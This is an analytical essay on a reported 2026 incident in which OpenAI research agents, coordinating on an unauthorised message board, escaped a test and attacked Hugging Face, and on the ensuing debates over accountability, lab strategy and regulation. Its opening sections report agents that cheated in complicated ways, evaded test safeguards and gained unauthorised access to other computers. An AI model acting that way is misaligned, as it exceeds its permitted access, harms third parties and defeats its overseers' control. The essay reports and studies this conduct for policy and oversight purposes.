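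Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded some of them for cheating in complicated ways. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment (making AI pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. LeCun blamed badly designed test environments, so he was right about only part of the cause.

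OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release. It also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model, and moved staff to work on safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account, but restarted two days later. People who respond to the most serious alerts must now stop the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff might have stopped the test on 27 June, if the alert had counted as one of the most serious.

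### Who investigated

METR and Redwood could question OpenAI and judge it, but they could not impose consequences, so they were not a full forum in Mark Bovens's sense. They read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and published 91 pages of findings. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decisions its staff made in May, in June and on 5 July. So the public has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about why people failed to stop them. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

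Hinton has compared the attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to Portfolio. The American government responded more strongly to the 1979 accident. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry two weeks after it. Congress gave the commission the power to compel testimony, and it reported within seven months. In the six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the most detailed investigations were OpenAI's own and one that OpenAI had arranged with METR and Redwood.

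Some officials did use their powers. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. These inquiries matter more because Hugging Face, the victim, had little wish to fight. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the same July statement in which OpenAI admitted responsibility. Criminal law is also a poor fit, because American computer-crime law mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI intended this one.

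### Who could have prevented it

The on-call staff were closest to the test and had the best opportunity to intervene. They knew on 27 June that agents were using an unauthorised message board to move through the network, and they let the test continue. Dennis Thompson would ask whether ignorance excuses them. It partly does, because a colleague's observation from May might have changed their decision, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had told them about it.

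That excuse is weaker for the company's leaders. They decide who must report what to whom, who may stop a test, and which safeguards run during it. If they did not know about the message board, this was partly because they had not made sure someone would tell them. By introducing new rules on reporting and stopping tests, OpenAI in effect admitted that its earlier arrangements were inadequate. An engineer who misjudged one alert bears some blame, but less than the executives who let the company test a powerful hacking system without its best alarm.

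Outside evaluators could have done little, because OpenAI brought them in afterwards. An evaluator working inside the company in May might have recognised the message board as a serious problem. But OpenAI's own team had seen the board, and that was not enough, so the evaluator would also have needed the authority to stop the test, or at least a direct route to someone who had it.

The founders could have done even less. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and nothing they changed in their own research in 2026 would have affected those tests. They could have influenced them only through legislation, which Hinton and Bengio had tried when they supported SB 1047. The bill's duties, such as being able to shut a model down, might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had that ability but did not know it needed to use it. But they would have given a public official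 reason to ask about internal testing two years earlier. Legislators who rejected such duties are answerable for leaving the rules for such tests to the companies, though not for any particular test.

### The case for building it carefully

If the leaders of frontier laboratories know that AI is dangerous, they need a reason for building it. OpenAI's founders believed that somebody would build it regardless. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public when Musk sued OpenAI.

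They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit with no need to earn a return for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that arguing for safety was not enough, because it had to be among the leaders in AI to influence how AI affected society. To reduce the risk of a race, it also promised that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

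Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and that he never saw it as fixed. A careful company could therefore make AI safer even if it could not stop others from building it. It could publish its safety methods for rivals to use, and its success would show that a company could be careful and still succeed. He calls this a "race to the top".

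His best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, since laboratories compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but the only evidence he gives is his own experience.

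Amodei's argument resembles Hinton's "normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work, but it is harder to support. Hinton's excuse would hold even if his replacement had been exactly like him. Amodei has to show that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would have taken its place, and that its presence does not make those companies more reckless. Norbert Wiener gave a similar reason in 1948 for not abandoning his field.

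### Whether careful companies speed up the race

Critics reply that each careful company adds another competitor. An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that, without a careful company, the leading developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company then enters the field. It has an even chance of building powerful AI first, and a 4% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If its rival's risk is now x, the overall risk is

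½ × 4% + ½ × x

If the rival behaves as before, x stays at 10% and the total falls to 7%. But if the rival hurries to keep up and x rises to 20%, the total is 12%, and the careful company would have done better to stay out. The two effects cancel when x is 16%. Amodei believes Anthropic's example lowers x, while his critics believe its competition raises it.

A theoretical model from 2013 gives the critics some support. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams could increase the danger. Better information about the other teams' progress could also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions.

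The history also supports them, since two of the leading competitors in the race were founded partly on arguments for restraining it. Altman and his colleagues founded OpenAI to keep Google from building advanced AI first, and ChatGPT then pushed Google to move faster. People who left OpenAI over its approach to safety founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the company in front, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two, though he believes its record supports the strategy. Nobody can check that claim directly, because that would require comparing the world with one without Anthropic.

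### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei decided that careful building was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason is that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast. He acknowledges that Anthropic had similar, less serious incidents, and doesn't treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone.

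He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

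The second step needs government help partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. If three car makers agreed to delay their new models, a court would probably treat them as a cartel.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair answer to people who ask why he did not sign the 2023 pause letter. It also implies that timing a slowdown well depends on judging when models can teach researchers enough, and the people best informed about this run the companies.

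Altman agreed within days and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also supported the idea, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have protected Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack.

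Governments were less welcoming. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. Trying to keep China behind makes it hard to ask China to slow down too.

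Others suspected a commercial motive, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Michael Burry suggested that company heads were either hiding a slowdown in progress or trying to raise their valuations, according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. But a company with something to hide would be unlikely to admit evaluators who can report incidents. A better criticism is that in September Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps, the one that would not slow it down. In November he said that the evaluators had started work and that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards a wider framework, which includes limits on speed. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

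### Hinton's charge

In his November interview with the *Guardian*, Hinton said that Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understood the risks and did not care, because they would "rather have the money". Tom's Guide quotes him as adding that this was his belief. Altman had said in September that the world should trust companies like his because they felt the weight of their responsibility, but Hinton told the *Guardian* that he did not trust Altman at all.

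Hinton can't observe what these men care about, and some of their actions count against his view. After the attack, OpenAI accepted delays to important research, at what it called significant cost. But the failure was embarrassing and had drawn the attention of state prosecutors, so even an indifferent company might have paused. Altman's worries about AI in 2015 also look sincere, but someone can worry sincerely about a danger and still give it too little weight when money is at stake.

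Hinton made a more testable complaint to NDTV, that companies say they want regulation but generally oppose any particular rule. This describes the fight over SB 1047 well, but by 2026 it was less true of the companies' public positions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on the day Hugging Face announced the attack, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all put forward similar detailed proposals within five weeks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. Anthropic had also supported specific bills in California, New York and Illinois. The other companies' support for regulation will be tested when a legislature is about to pass a law that would cost them money.

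Hinton is gentler about Anthropic. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes a podcast interview in which he said the company was doing its best but was "caught in a bind" because it had to raise money to compete. If competition forces even well-meaning executives to hurry, replacing Altman with a kinder person would change little, and the remedy has to be a rule that binds all the companies.

### Must companies maximise profit?

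Hinton said in the same interview that companies have a legal duty to try to maximise profits for their shareholders, but no legal duty "to not wipe out human beings". He was thinking mainly of large listed companies. The claim is wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic because of their legal form, and exaggerated for the others.

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document. So Anthropic's directors may give up profit to make a model safer. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that the directors would consider only its mission on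 these questions, not the shareholders' profits.

Google's parent company and Meta are ordinary corporations, and their directors have to serve the shareholders. But American courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made honestly and with proper information. A board that delayed a model to avoid a disaster could easily argue that the disaster would have hurt the company. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders can't remove him for being cautious. The law gives him more freedom than Hinton suggests, so it's harder for him to blame the law for his choices.

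Hinton's underlying worry still holds despite the correction. Delaware law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to put safety first but generally does not require them to. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and they usually need to hold at least 2% of the shares. People whom a carelessly developed model might harm have no such right. Public benefit status therefore does little to prevent carelessness, although directors can't excuse it by claiming a legal duty to put profit first.

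### What the law required in late 2026

Most of the rules apply to models that companies release, while the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside a laboratory.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the law presumes that it carries systemic risk. Its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

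But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. Legislators wanted to spare laboratories paperwork over experiments that never affect the public. The exemptions make sense for a university student's small model, but OpenAI's internal research model affected the public without ever reaching the market. Henna Virkkunen's assurance that the Act can deal with rogue systems may hold for those on sale in Europe, but it's doubtful for one that escapes from a test.

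California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Its rules on reporting incidents are narrower. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce it. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified.

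From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that New York and California already require companies to publish such information, but New York's law has not yet taken effect. Illinois legislators proposed a similar transparency measure, SB 315. Anthropic now wants laws to also require independent evaluators to review what companies publish.

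At the federal level, the only commitment is a voluntary one. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The signatories can't be sued or fined for ignoring it. In an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets. The comparison is apt, though the accord does at least involve outsiders, who can tell the public if a company breaks its promise.

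### Approval before release

Hinton wants a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. Developers would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm. He says the companies want governments to treat AI as they treated thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and whose makers faced lawsuits only after it was on sale. The example supports his argument, because thousands of affected children were born in Europe but few in the United States, where an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

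Good statistical evidence would be much harder to produce for AI. If a model completes n independent trials without a disaster, an examiner can be 95% confident only that the chance of disaster in each trial is below about

3 / n

The developer would need about three million clean trials to show that the chance is below one in a million. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. An authority would have to rely partly on other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model and whether its safeguards resist attack.

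Requiring approval only before release would also have missed the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The FDA requires a company to get permission before it tests a new drug on people, long before it can sell the drug. An AI agency could likewise require permission before a laboratory tests agents with dangerous skills and weak safeguards, which is the stage at which OpenAI lost control. This would be more intrusive than any rule in force in 2026, and it would need inspectors who understood the tests.

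### The international proposals

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The appeal refers to systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to other computers, which plainly includes the attack on Hugging Face.

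The leaders want companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passes certain levels of ability. Hinton supports the plan, and Portfolio reported in November that 32 countries besides Finland had backed it.

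Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding and does not specify which abilities would trigger a meeting. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, so the governments that signed can't inspect them, though they can regulate what companies sell in their own countries.

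France produced its own agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, and this one included companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and be ready to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Canada, Finland, Norway, Bahrain and the Netherlands joined France, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. In July, OpenAI failed to warn others early or stop a system that was misbehaving. A government that wants to hold it to its promise to do both will first have to turn that promise into law.
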